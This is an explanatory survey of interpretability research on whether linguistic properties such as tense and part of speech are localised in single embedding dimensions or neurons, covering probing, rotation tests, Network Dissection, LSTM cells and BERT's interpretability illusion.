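# Linguistic properties in individual dimensions of neural embeddings

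## Dimensions, directions and localised properties

A neural language model represents a word, or a piece of a word, as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The list is called an *embedding*, and each number in it is a *dimension*, or coordinate. An embedding is also a vector, a point in a space with one axis for each number. Embeddings contain a good deal of grammatical information. For example, a simple classifier can usually predict from an English verb's embedding whether the verb is past or present, even though the model's training text had no grammatical labels.

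The embedding of a past-tense verb might differ from that of a present-tense verb in a few numbers and match it, on average, in the rest, or it might differ slightly in every number. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018), Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues investigated which was true of translation models and language models, at a time when much computer vision research already examined single units. They called the dimensions of an embedding "neurons", as do many later papers. This causes some confusion because most current language models also contain units of another kind called neurons.

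### Static and contextual embeddings

Older embeddings are static, meaning that each word type (each distinct spelling) has the same vector in every sentence. *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information* (Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues, 2016) introduced fastText, the static model most relevant here. fastText is trained to predict which words occur near a given word in a large body of text. That word's vector should produce a high score with nearby words and a low score with words drawn at random. The score is a dot product, calculated by multiplying two vectors number by number and adding up the results.

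FastText extended earlier models by using spelling. It keeps a vector for every sequence of three to six characters, counting the end of a word as a character. It builds a word's 300-dimensional vector by summing the vectors of the sequences inside it and one for the whole word. Verbs in *-ed* therefore share part of their vector. On Czech analogy questions (A is to B as C is to D), accuracy rose from 52.8% for the comparable model without spelling to 77.8% on syntax, and from 25.7% to 27.5% on meaning.

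A static embedding gives a word the same vector in every sentence, so the vector cannot reflect grammatical properties that change with context. *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell, 2020) gives the example of the verb "make", which is singular in "I make" and plural in "they make". fastText has a single vector for both.

Contextual embeddings give each occurrence of a word its own vector. The best-known early model of this kind is BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018). Its tokens are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. In training, BERT learns to predict a random 15% of the tokens, most of them masked, from the text on both sides. The vector for "make" can therefore reflect the "I" or "they" before it as well as the words after it. GPT-type models use only the text to the left. BERT's base version has 12 layers and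 768 dimensions, and its large version has 24 layers and 1,024 dimensions.

BERT produces a vector for a word at every layer, so researchers have to choose which layers to study. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues used the final layer, while Antverg and Belinkov (2021) used layers 2, 7 and 12 in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*. When the model split a word into pieces, both teams averaged the vectors of the pieces.

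### Where the numbers sit in a transformer

BERT and most later language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that all have the same design. The path of one word through BERT's base version looks like this:

```
"has"
  |
  v
RESIDUAL STREAM: 768 dimensions
  |
  |--> attention: brings in information from other words
  |      --> adds 768 numbers to the stream
  |
  |--> MLP: 768 numbers --> 3,072 MLP NEURONS --> 768 numbers
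  |      --> adds these to the stream
  v
RESIDUAL STREAM: the same 768 dimensions, new values
  |
  v
next layer (12 in all), then the prediction
```

The *residual stream* is the running vector down the left-hand side. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define it as a sum:

$$\mathbf{r}^{(i)} = \mathbf{r}^{(i-1)} + \mathbf{a}^{(i)} + \mathbf{m}^{(i)}$$

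Here $\mathbf{r}^{(i)}$ is the stream after layer $i$, $\mathbf{a}^{(i)}$ is the output of that layer's attention block and $\mathbf{m}^{(i)}$ is the output of its MLP, or feed-forward block. The equation omits BERT's rescaling of the vector after each addition. This description draws heavily on *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which compares the stream to a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, but layers take their input from it and add their results back.

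The MLP works in three steps, which *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sets out: project the vector up to a larger one, typically four times as wide; apply a nonlinear function to each number separately; project the result back down. An *MLP neuron* is one of the numbers in the wide middle vector, after the nonlinear function. The whole block is then a sum over neurons, in the form that *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) uses:

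$$\mathbf{y} = \sum_{i} \sigma(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{k}_i)\,\mathbf{v}_i$$

Each neuron has an input pattern $\mathbf{k}_i$ and a fixed output vector $\mathbf{v}_i$. The dot product of $\mathbf{k}_i$ and the incoming vector $\mathbf{x}$ measures how well they match, and the nonlinear function $\sigma$ turns the match into the neuron's activation. The neuron then adds $\mathbf{v}_i$, scaled by the activation, to the stream.

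Unlike an MLP neuron, a dimension of the residual stream has no input pattern or nonlinear function. Its value is the sum of what all earlier components have added to it. BERT-base has 36,864 MLP neurons across its twelve layers, and they all write to the same 768 dimensions, as do the attention blocks. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues use "neuron" to mean one of these dimensions, while Arora and colleagues use it to mean a unit in the middle of an MLP. A finding about one does not carry over to the other. In particular, the nonlinear function acts on each MLP neuron separately, which gives those units a *privileged basis* (axes that features are more likely to align with because of the architecture), whereas no such function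 acts on the dimensions of the residual stream.

### Attributes and probes

Most of the properties studied are *morphosyntactic attributes*, the grammatical categories that languages mark on words. The English verb "has" is marked for person (third), number (singular) and tense (present). Each attribute has a fixed set of possible values, and a word's grammatical tag lists its attributes and their values. Case, which marks a noun's role in the sentence, has 32 values in UniMorph, the cross-language scheme that Torroba Hennigen and colleagues use, though most languages have far fewer. The labels come from treebanks, which are collections of sentences with grammatical annotation for every word.

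To find out whether a model's vectors hold an attribute, researchers train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts the attribute's value from a vector. They run annotated sentences through a trained language model, which stays unchanged, and record the vector for each word that has the attribute (for gender, Antverg and Belinkov leave out English words such as "pizza"). They then train the probe on these vectors and test it on words left out of its training. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) traces the method to work from 2015 on static word vectors and stresses that the score depends on the probe and the annotated data as well as on the model.

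A probe's accuracy also needs to be compared with a baseline. In Latin, always guessing the most common value gives 65% accuracy, and the probe of Torroba Hennigen and colleagues averaged only slightly more.

Many probes are linear, meaning that they multiply the value of each dimension by a weight, add up the results and compare the total with a threshold. The weights define a *direction* in the embedding space, which is a weighted combination of dimensions. A direction may lie along one axis, in which case only one weight is nonzero, or it may combine all the dimensions.

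An ordinary probe tests whether an attribute can be predicted from the whole vector. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues call this extrinsic probing. Their *intrinsic probing* also examines how the vector encodes the attribute, and in which dimensions. They borrow two terms from cognitive science, calling an attribute *focal* if a few dimensions carry most of the information about it and *dispersed* if it takes many. Other papers use "localized" or "focused" for focal and "distributed" for dispersed. The difference is one of degree, and by this measure attributes in both fastText and BERT tend to be focal. On average, about 10 dimensions of fastText and about 35 of BERT's 768 were enough to predict an attribute nearly as well as a larger selection could.

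### Three claims that come apart

A result like that invites three conclusions, and the literature does not always keep them separate.

- *A property can be read from a few dimensions.* The evidence is a probe that has access to those dimensions alone and still predicts the property on new words.
- *The model uses those dimensions.* The evidence is an intervention: change the dimensions and see whether the model's predictions change, with respect to that property and preferably nothing else.
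- *The axes themselves are meaningful.* The evidence is a comparison: single dimensions have to do better than the coordinates that result from turning the axes in some random way.

A probe can find information in a model's vectors that the model does not use. Belinkov attributes this to the probe being trained separately, after the model and without regard to the model's task, so its accuracy describes only what is in the vectors. He cites an experiment in which he, Ravichander and Hovy built training data where every example had the same value of some linguistic property, so that the property could not help with the task. A probe could still learn to predict the property from the resulting model's vectors. Antverg and Belinkov found a similar difference among individual dimensions: those that hold information about an attribute overlap only partly with those the model relies on.

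A model can also depend heavily on a property that is spread across many dimensions. If tense is encoded along a direction with components in all 768 dimensions, later layers can easily use it, because each layer begins by taking weighted combinations of all the dimensions. A researcher who examines dimensions one at a time would find almost no trace of it.

Some axes will lie closer to the tense direction than others even if the axes are arbitrary, so finding a few informative dimensions does not establish that the axes are meaningful. Finding dimensions that respond to several things does not rule it out either. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) observe that a *polysemantic* unit, one that responds to several apparently unrelated things, may still favour one of them more than a random mixture of all the units would.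 They also separate two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that axes recur, meaning that independently trained models arrive at similar ones. The second is that axes have content, meaning that an axis lines up with something a linguist could name.

### Two tenses and a 45-degree turn

A two-dimensional example shows the dependence on axes. Suppose that past-tense and present-tense verbs are equally common and form two round clouds of points. Past-tense verbs average −2 on the first axis and present-tense verbs average +2. Both groups average 0 on the second axis. Within each group, the verbs vary independently on the two axes, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1 on each. The group averages are therefore 4 standard deviations apart, entirely along the first axis.

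The best rule using only the first coordinate classifies a verb as present tense if that coordinate is above 0. It misclassifies a verb that lies more than 2 standard deviations from its cloud's mean towards the other cloud, so its accuracy is $\Phi(2)$, or 97.7%, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. The second coordinate alone gives 50%, the same as guessing, and both together give 97.7%, so tense in this example is as focal as it could be.

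Now leave the points where they are and turn the axes by 45 degrees. If the old coordinates of a verb are $x$ and $y$, the new ones are

$$u = \frac{x+y}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{y-x}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Each axis now accounts for half of the squared distance between the tenses. The tense averages are ±1.41 on $u$ and ∓1.41 on $v$. Because the clouds are round, each still has a standard deviation of 1 along both new axes. A classifier that uses either coordinate alone therefore gets $\Phi(1.41)$, or 92.1%, of the verbs right. A linear probe that uses both still gets 97.7%, because it learns the combination $(u-v)/\sqrt{2}$, which equals the old $x$.

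The turn changed no distance between any two verbs and destroyed no information about tense. Only the localisation changed.

The loss is mild in two dimensions but can be larger in 768. A rotation can spread the same separation of 4 standard deviations evenly over all the axes, and the best rule using any $k$ coordinates then has an accuracy of $\Phi(2\sqrt{k/768})$.

| Position of the axes | Best single coordinate | All coordinates |
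|---|---|---|
| Tense along one axis | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Two axes, turned by 45 degrees | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| Tense spread evenly over 768 axes | 52.9% | 97.7% |

If information about tense were spread evenly across the coordinates, 35 of them would reach only 66.5%. An even spread is the worst case for reading tense from a few coordinates, and a random rotation would leave some coordinates more informative than others.

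Real embeddings are less regular than round clouds. The probe of Torroba Hennigen and colleagues also fits one normal distribution to each value of an attribute, but it lets each distribution have its own spread and orientation. When the spread differs between directions, rotating the axes changes the noise on each coordinate as well as the gap between the averages, so the single-coordinate scores change by different amounts than they would for round clouds. The best possible score from all the coordinates together stays the same.

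Whether a trained model's axes are special or arbitrary matters to anyone who studies or edits single units. Antverg and Belinkov list possible benefits of such work, including control over a model's output and models with fewer parameters. According to De Varda and colleagues, if the axes are arbitrary, reading one dimension or setting it to zero tells a researcher no more than doing the same to a random direction. If the axes are special, methods that look only at distances between vectors miss whatever the axes add, because those methods give the same answer for every rotation. Elhage and colleagues argued in 2021 that the residual stream has no special axes, since one could rotate it, along with every matrix that touches it, without changing the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that this expectation fails in practice. De Varda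 and colleagues compared the axes of 12 models with random rotations of them and describe the axes as "partially canonical".

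## Single units found by looking at what activates them

The oldest way to study a single unit is to look at the inputs that activate it most. A researcher runs a large collection of inputs through a trained network, records the unit's value for each one, and looks for something shared by the ten or twenty inputs with the highest values. If a unit's top images all show dogs, the researcher calls it a dog detector. This method requires no grammatical labels or classifier.

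Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wrote this procedure as a formula. The top input for unit $i$ is

$$x' = \arg\max_{x \in \mathcal{I}} \langle \phi(x), e_i \rangle$$

Here $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of inputs, $\phi(x)$ is the vector of activations in one layer, and $e_i$ is a vector with 1 in position $i$ and 0 everywhere else. The dot product of $\phi(x)$ and $e_i$ is the activation of unit $i$.

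The formula also works with any other vector in place of $e_i$. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), a framework for testing descriptions of units, defines a unit as any function that turns an input into a single number, which includes directions. Szegedy and colleagues sorted images by random directions, which are random weighted combinations of all the units in a layer, and compared the results with the lists for single units.

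Szegedy and colleagues tried this on a network that classifies handwritten digits and on AlexNet, which classifies photographs. In both networks, the images that scored highest on a random direction seemed to have as much in common as those that scored highest on a single unit. For example, the top digits for one unit shared a round lower stroke, and the top digits for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. They concluded that the information lies in the space as a whole rather than in individual units. They also considered single dimensions of word embeddings unlikely to carry meaning.

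If they were right, naming units would be pointless, because a name would fit a random mixture of units just as well. But their evidence for this was a few rows of images, which they judged by eye.

### Network Dissection

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced judgement by eye with a score. They studied convolutional networks, in which each unit applies the same filter at every position in an image, producing a map of where it activates. They compared these maps with Broden, a dataset that combines several image collections and labels 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels mark exact regions of the image.

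The procedure has four steps:

1. Record the unit's map for every image, and find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions.
2. Enlarge each map to the size of its image and keep only the positions above the threshold.
3. For each concept, measure how well these positions match the labelled regions.
4. Give the unit the label of its best-matching concept, provided that the match is good enough.

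The measure in the third step is *intersection over union*, or IoU:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\sum_n |U_n \cap C_n|}{\sum_n |U_n \cup C_n|}$$

$U_n$ is the part of image $n$ where the unit's activation is above its threshold, $C_n$ is the part labelled with the concept, and the sums run over the images. The score is the area the two share, divided by the area that at least one covers.

A unit needs an IoU above 0.04 to count as a detector. This cut-off is less lenient than it looks, because the threshold in the first step limits how high the score can go. If a concept covers 5% of the total image area and a unit is active on 0.5% of the total, the unit can score at most 0.10, even if it is active only where the concept appears. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

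Human raters also checked the labels. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, they found 194 of the 256 units interpretable. For those units, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels that other people had written. The figures were 37% and 82% in the first layer, where Broden had few suitable words for what the units responded to. The method can't identify a concept that is missing from Broden's vocabulary, even if a unit detects it.

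Bau and colleagues tested the claim about random directions by applying a random rotation to those 256 units and scoring the new coordinates in the same way. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses. If most directions were interpretable, a rotation would have changed which concepts had detectors but not how many did.

As in the example of the two tenses, the rotation destroyed no information, because the next layer could undo it exactly by applying the reverse rotation to its input. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, also checked that a network can learn from rotated coordinates. They froze the lower layers of a scene classifier and retrained the upper ones, with and without a random rotation between the two. Accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without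 it. They repeated the interpretability test ten times on versions of AlexNet trained on scenes and on objects, and the number of detectors dropped in both.

Their examples also help explain why Szegedy and colleagues saw no difference. After one rotation, the image patches that most strongly activated the best direction for the concept "head" looked highly consistent, but over the whole dataset that direction matched the labelled heads less well than the best single unit did. A list of top images shows only whether the strongest activations have something in common, whereas IoU falls when a unit misses heads or responds to other things.

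The result does not carry over directly to the dimensions of a language model's residual stream. AlexNet applies a nonlinear function to each convolutional unit separately, so these units have a privileged basis, as MLP neurons do. The result also depends on training, since batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations during training, considerably reduced the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation lets the network rotate its axes more easily as it learns. Later researchers ran rotation tests on language models.

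Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, applied the method to VGG-16, a deeper network that classifies scenes. They found that the 512 units of its last convolutional layer matched 51 types of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. One unit responded to aeroplanes, although the network's training labels named scenes, such as "runway" and "hangar", but not objects. On a different set of photographs, a simple threshold on that unit separated aeroplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

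They also tested whether the network relied on such units by forcing some of them to output zero. The four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts were labelled snow, mountain, house and tree. With those four set to zero, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. With the 20 most important units set to zero, it fell to 53.5%, close to guessing, while accuracy over all 365 types of scene barely changed.

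Giving each unit one label can hide part of what it does. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) examined the layers just before the output of an image classifier and found that their units tended to respond to several concepts. Attempts to generate the image that would most activate one of these units kept producing a cross between a yellow dog and a bathtub.

### Cells that follow quotes, grammar and sentiment

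Many language models of the mid-2010s were recurrent networks, which read text from left to right and update a running vector at each step. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, studied a common type, the LSTM (long short-term memory network). An LSTM has a memory vector $c$, whose entries they call cells. At each step $t$ it updates the vector as follows:

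$$c_t = f \odot c_{t-1} + i \odot g$$

The vector $g$ is the proposed new content, and $\odot$ means elementwise multiplication. The gates $f$ and $i$ hold values between 0 and 1 that set, respectively, how much of each cell's old value to keep and how much new content to add. LSTM cells also have a privileged basis, because the gates act on each cell separately. Rotating the memory would generally change what the network computes, and no adjustment of the weights would exactly compensate.

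Karpathy and colleagues trained networks to predict the next character in *War and Peace* or in the Linux source code. They coloured the text according to the value of a single cell. One cell tracked the position within a line, starting at a high value and falling with every character until the next line began. Other cells were active inside quotation marks or comments, and one became more active as the code was indented more deeply.

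The quotation cell kept track of a quotation of about 230 characters, even though the error signal in training reached back only 100 characters and the network could not directly learn longer dependencies. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such cells first learn from shorter passages and then generalise. They chose their examples for being interpretable, so the examples show that such cells exist but not how common they are.

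In *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*, Kádár and colleagues (2016) looked for units that respond to grammar. Their model processed image captions with two separate recurrent networks, one trained to predict features of the matching image and the other to predict the next word. The researchers recorded the value of every hidden dimension at every word and listed the short word sequences that activated each dimension most.

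Many units responded to a topic, such as home electronics or teddy bears. Some units in the next-word network responded to a combination of topic and grammar. One had its highest values for a noun naming a vehicle followed by a verb of travel, as in "other cars driving".

Reading lists like these for every unit is slow, so the team used a classifier to choose which units to examine. It predicted each word's grammatical function from the hidden vector, the word itself and the neighbouring words. Since the words were already inputs, a unit would tend to receive a large weight only if it added information that the words didn't provide. The units with the largest weights included one that responded to "his", "her" and "their", one that responded to "two" and "three", and one that responded to "and" and "or".

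These units could still be word detectors, since each responds to only a few words with the same function. A unit for the objects of prepositions is better evidence of grammar. The 20 contexts that activated it most all had a preposition followed by a determiner and a noun, with several prepositions represented. But the nouns were all related to the outdoors, so even this unit did not isolate the grammatical function.

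The best-known single unit in a language model of this period responds to sentiment. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained an LSTM variant with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews. They trained it only to predict the next byte of text, without labels marking reviews as positive or negative.

They found the unit through linear classifiers trained on the model's vectors, rather than by listing the inputs that activated it most. When there were few labelled examples, a penalty that pushes most weights to zero improved the results, which suggested that few units mattered. They then examined how much each unit contributed to the classifications, which led them to a single one.

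A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues infer that almost all of the model's information about sentiment is in this one unit. However, the other 4,095 units could contain much of the same information. Testing them without the sentiment unit would show whether they do.

They also fixed the unit's value while the model generated text. Setting it to +1 produced positive reviews, and setting it to −1 produced negative ones, though some of the negative reviews contained positive sentences. This shows that the model uses the unit. Ablation later provided similar evidence for units that track grammatical number in LSTMs.

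Product reviews are probably a favourable case because a reviewer's opinion affects much of the wording the model has to predict. Sentiment is also not a grammatical category.

### The interpretability illusion

Kádár and colleagues drew all their examples from image captions. The same units might have had quite different top contexts in another kind of text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this problem in BERT.

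They ran 624,712 sentences through the base version of BERT. The sentences came from Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text and a collection of novels. For each sentence, they took the final-layer vector of the special token that opens every BERT input, which is commonly used to represent a whole sentence. They call the 768 dimensions of this vector neurons, but these are dimensions of the residual stream rather than MLP neurons.

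The sentences that most activated dimension 221 differed across datasets. In the Quora set, they asked about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, they began with a date and described historical events. In the novels, they described characters pulling out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies. Someone who saw only one of these lists would probably have named the dimension with some confidence.

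To find out how common this was, the team showed annotators sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top ten sentences for a dimension, the top ten for a random direction, or ten random sentences. Two annotators judged each set. They knew which source the sentences came from, but not whether the set contained top sentences or random ones.

| Sentences shown | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Average number of sentences that fit a pattern |
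|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a dimension | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.8 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.9 |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.1 |

Annotators found far more patterns in the top sentences than in the random sets, so the patterns were not purely imagined. But they found them as often for random directions as for dimensions, as Szegedy and colleagues had reported for images. The patterns also changed with the text, and a dimension had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four sources.

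Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for the illusion. One is that each source occupies its own region of BERT's embedding space. A linear classifier could identify a sentence's source with high accuracy. The Quora sentences and the novel sentences that most activate a given dimension therefore lie in different regions of that space.

The more important reason is that BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so each topic forms a cluster. Suppose the Quora questions formed three tight clusters, about songs, exams and programming, with average values of 3, 1 and −2 on some dimension. The top ten sentences would then all be about songs. If the novels had clusters about travel, flirtation and violence at 2, 0 and −1, their top sentences would all be about travel. Each list would show only which cluster had the highest values on the dimension, not that the dimension represents songs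 or travel. The same would happen along a random direction, because some cluster has to lie furthest along any direction.

To test this explanation, the team compared the similarities among a direction's top sentences with the similarities between each of those sentences and its nearest neighbours in the full space. If the top sentences all come from one cluster, the two sets of similarities should overlap. The average overlap was higher for directions in which annotators had found a pattern (0.026) than for the others (0.010).

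A few unusual sentences also appeared on many lists. The 1% of Quora questions furthest from the rest accounted for 48% of all top places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric filled 56 of them. But removing the most distant 10% of sentences did not eliminate the illusion.

The third reason is human error. Some annotators saw far more patterns than others, from about 0.6 per direction to 1.6.

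### Looking at the whole range of activations

A top-ten list from Quora covers only ten of 164,246 sentences, so Bolukbasi and colleagues also examined each dimension over its whole range. They divided the sentences from each source into five equal groups, from the lowest values to the highest, and counted how often each of 915 common tokens appeared in each group. They then checked whether each token's frequency rose or fell steadily across the groups.

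Five groups can be ordered in 5! = 120 ways, so they would fall into one of these two orders by chance 1.7% of the time. Within a single source, between 23% and 30% of dimension-token pairs did so. In all four sources at once, 1.9% did, compared with about one in 13 million expected by chance if the sources were independent.

Some dimensions of BERT have a consistent relationship with certain words across very different kinds of text. The tokens "is", "are", "was" and "were" were among those with the most such relationships, each with between 86 and 99 of the 768 dimensions. These words differ in tense and number, so the pattern may partly reflect grammar, though it could also reflect differences in style. The count does not include random directions for comparison, so it cannot show that BERT's own axes are better than any others.

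Voita and colleagues, in *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023), used statistics of this kind on the MLP neurons of larger transformers, recording only whether each neuron was active at a given token. Some neurons were dead, meaning never active on any text in a diverse collection. Others, which they call n-gram neurons, responded to particular tokens or short token sequences. Larger models had more of these specialised neurons, and the difference between large and small models was greater for longer sequences. In each layer, the n-gram neurons mostly responded to sequences that earlier layers had not covered.

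A few of the neurons that seemed dead turned out to be active at the first few positions of a text and nowhere else. This led the team to look for neurons that depend on position rather than content. They used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(\text{act}, \text{pos}) = \sum_{a,\,p} P(a,p)\,\log\frac{P(a,p)}{P(a)\,P(p)}$$

Here $a$ indicates whether the neuron is active and $p$ is the token's position, from 1 to 2,048. The result is 0 if the neuron is active equally often at every position. With natural logarithms, it is 0.69 for a neuron that is always active in the first half of a text and never in the second. Voita and colleagues called a neuron positional if it scored above 0.05, so the term also covers neurons whose activity depends much less on position.

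They measured this on encyclopedia articles, mathematics problems and computer code, so a pattern specific to one kind of text would be easier to spot. Because the score uses every position, it does not depend on a person finding a theme in ten examples, but the researcher must decide in advance which property to look for. Position is easy to test because every token has one, but testing for tense or gender requires text with grammatical labels.

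## Ranking dimensions with classifiers and statistical tests

Grammatical labels let a researcher score every dimension against a property at once. The weights of a trained linear probe provide such scores, because a dimension with a large positive or negative weight tends to affect the prediction more than one with a weight near zero.

### Ranking by weight

Dalvi and colleagues, in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, used these weights to rank the dimensions of LSTM translation models and language models. They recorded the hidden vector of every word in 20,000 sentences and trained a linear classifier to predict each word's label, such as its part of speech. Training minimised this loss:

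$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log P_\theta(l_i \mid x_i) + \lambda_1 \lVert\theta\rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$$

The first term falls as the classifier gives a higher probability to the correct label $l_i$ of each word $x_i$. The other two terms penalize the sum of the absolute values of the weights $\theta$, written $\lVert\theta\rVert_1$, and the sum of their squares, $\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$. This combination of penalties is known as an *elastic net*, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of each one.

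The first penalty grows in proportion to a weight's size, even when the weight is very small, so it pushes many weights to exactly zero. The second penalizes large weights heavily and small ones hardly at all, so it spreads the weight over dimensions that carry the same information. The team wanted both effects because they expected some properties to depend on single dimensions and others on groups of dimensions.

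The classifier's accuracy depends heavily on the strength of the penalties. On English parts of speech, accuracy was 94.0% without penalties. A $\lambda_1$ of 0.01 reduced it to 47.7%, while a $\lambda_2$ of the same size reduced it only to 91.3%. The team set both to 0.00001, which gave 93.4%.

The classifier has a separate set of weights for each label. The team ranked the dimensions for each label by absolute weight. To combine these into one ranking, they started with the top dimensions that made up a small share of each label's total weight, then raised that share step by step, adding new dimensions to the list as they appeared.

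They checked the ranking in two ways. First, they set all but the top or bottom dimensions to zero and tested the classifier they already had. Then they trained a new classifier on the selected dimensions alone. The results for English parts of speech in a translation model were:

| Dimensions kept | Original classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| All | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| Top 10% | 69.8% | 89.1% |
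| Bottom 10% | 15.8% | 80.6% |
| Top 20% | 84.1% | 91.2% |
| Bottom 20% | 21.5% | 87.2% |

The large gap in the middle column is weak evidence for the ranking, because the original classifier relied mostly on the dimensions with large weights and was bound to do badly without them. Retraining is the better test, and it shows that even the lowest-ranked tenth of the dimensions contains much of the information. The gap after retraining was larger in the language model, where classifiers scored 85.8% with the top tenth and 62.4% with the bottom tenth.

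A baseline that guesses each word's most frequent tag scores 91.6%. The full vector improves on this by only about two points, and the top 20% of dimensions give no improvement. Some highly ranked dimensions may help identify common words rather than represent grammar.

Still, some single dimensions were clearly related to grammar. One was strongly positive for third-person singular present verbs, such as "supports", and strongly negative for past-tense forms, such as "misappropriated". The team also counted how many dimensions made up a quarter of each label's total weight. Nouns, verbs and adjectives took several dozen, while the names of months took a couple.

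### Four pretrained models

In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) applied the method to BERT, XLNet, ELMo and T-ELMo. XLNet is a transformer the size of BERT's base version that learns to predict words in varying orders. ELMo is a recurrent network, and T-ELMo is its transformer counterpart. The team concatenated the vectors from all layers, including the input embeddings, so each word's combined vector in BERT had 13 × 768 = 9,984 dimensions.

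They chose four labelling tasks. Two of them, part-of-speech tagging and semantic tagging, concern single words. Semantic tagging uses categories such as location and event. The other two tasks concern syntax. Chunking marks where short phrases begin and continue, and CCG supertagging gives each word a detailed label that describes how it combines with the words around it.

Instead of choosing the penalties by hand, the team searched for the pair that maximised

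$$S(\lambda_1, \lambda_2) = 0.5\,(A_t - A_b) - 0.5\,(A_z - A_l)$$

$A_t$ and $A_b$ are the accuracies with only the top or bottom 20% of dimensions unmasked. $A_z$ is the accuracy without penalties and $A_l$ the accuracy with the penalties under test. The formula favours penalties that produce a wide accuracy gap between top and bottom dimensions and a small overall loss of accuracy, so a wide gap in the final results is partly a product of the search.

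The team then retrained the classifier on the top-ranked dimensions, adding 1% of the total at a time, until its accuracy was within about half a percentage point of the score it got using all dimensions.

| Task | BERT | XLNet | T-ELMo | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions available | 9,984 | 9,984 | 7,168 | 3,072 |
| Parts of speech | 400 (4%) | 400 (4%) | 430 (6%) | 368 (12%) |
| Semantic tags | 400 (4%) | 400 (4%) | 716 (10%) | 307 (10%) |
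| Chunking | 1,000 (10%) | 1,000 (10%) | 860 (12%) | 983 (32%) |
| CCG supertags | 1,500 (15%) | 1,500 (15%) | 2,365 (33%) | 1,014 (33%) |

Syntax took more dimensions than word-level properties in every model, but the numbers depend on the tolerance. With a looser tolerance of about two points, BERT needed 250 dimensions for parts of speech and 698 for CCG supertags.

Four hundred dimensions is a small share of 9,984 but more than half the size of one BERT layer. It is also far more than the roughly 35 that Torroba Hennigen and colleagues needed for an average attribute. However, the tasks differ, because a part-of-speech tagger has to separate dozens of tags at once.

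The ranking was not very informative for CCG supertags. Masking all but the top 20% of BERT's dimensions, without retraining, gave an accuracy of 75.1%, compared with 71.1% when keeping a random 20%. For parts of speech, the figures were 90.2% and 28.5%.

A probe with thousands of inputs can also memorise which words have which tags. To measure this, Durrani and colleagues used a control task that assigns each word type a random label, which a probe can learn only by memorising words. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For parts of speech in BERT, selectivity rose from 14.5 points with all dimensions to 31.7 with the selected 400. Some of this rise would likely have happened whichever dimensions they kept, because a probe with fewer inputs has less capacity to memorise.

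The models also differed in which layers the selected dimensions came from. In XLNet and T-ELMo, most of the dimensions for parts of speech came from lower layers, while those for CCG supertags came from higher ones. In BERT, every layer contributed to every task, although the final layers still contributed most to CCG. XLNet used fewer dimensions per tag than the other models but a similar total, so its tags shared fewer dimensions.

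### Why weights can mislead

The weights of a linear classifier show how it combines the dimensions, but they do not directly measure how much information each dimension contains.

One problem is correlation between dimensions. Suppose two dimensions always have the same value, and their weights must sum to 1. The classifier makes the same predictions with weights of 1 and 0 as with 0.5 and 0.5. The first penalty is also the same, so with that penalty alone, one dimension could rank near the top and its exact copy at the bottom. The second penalty is smaller for the equal split, because $0.5^2 + 0.5^2$ is less than $1^2$. The copies then rank equally, but a less informative dimension with a weight of 0.6 would rank above both.

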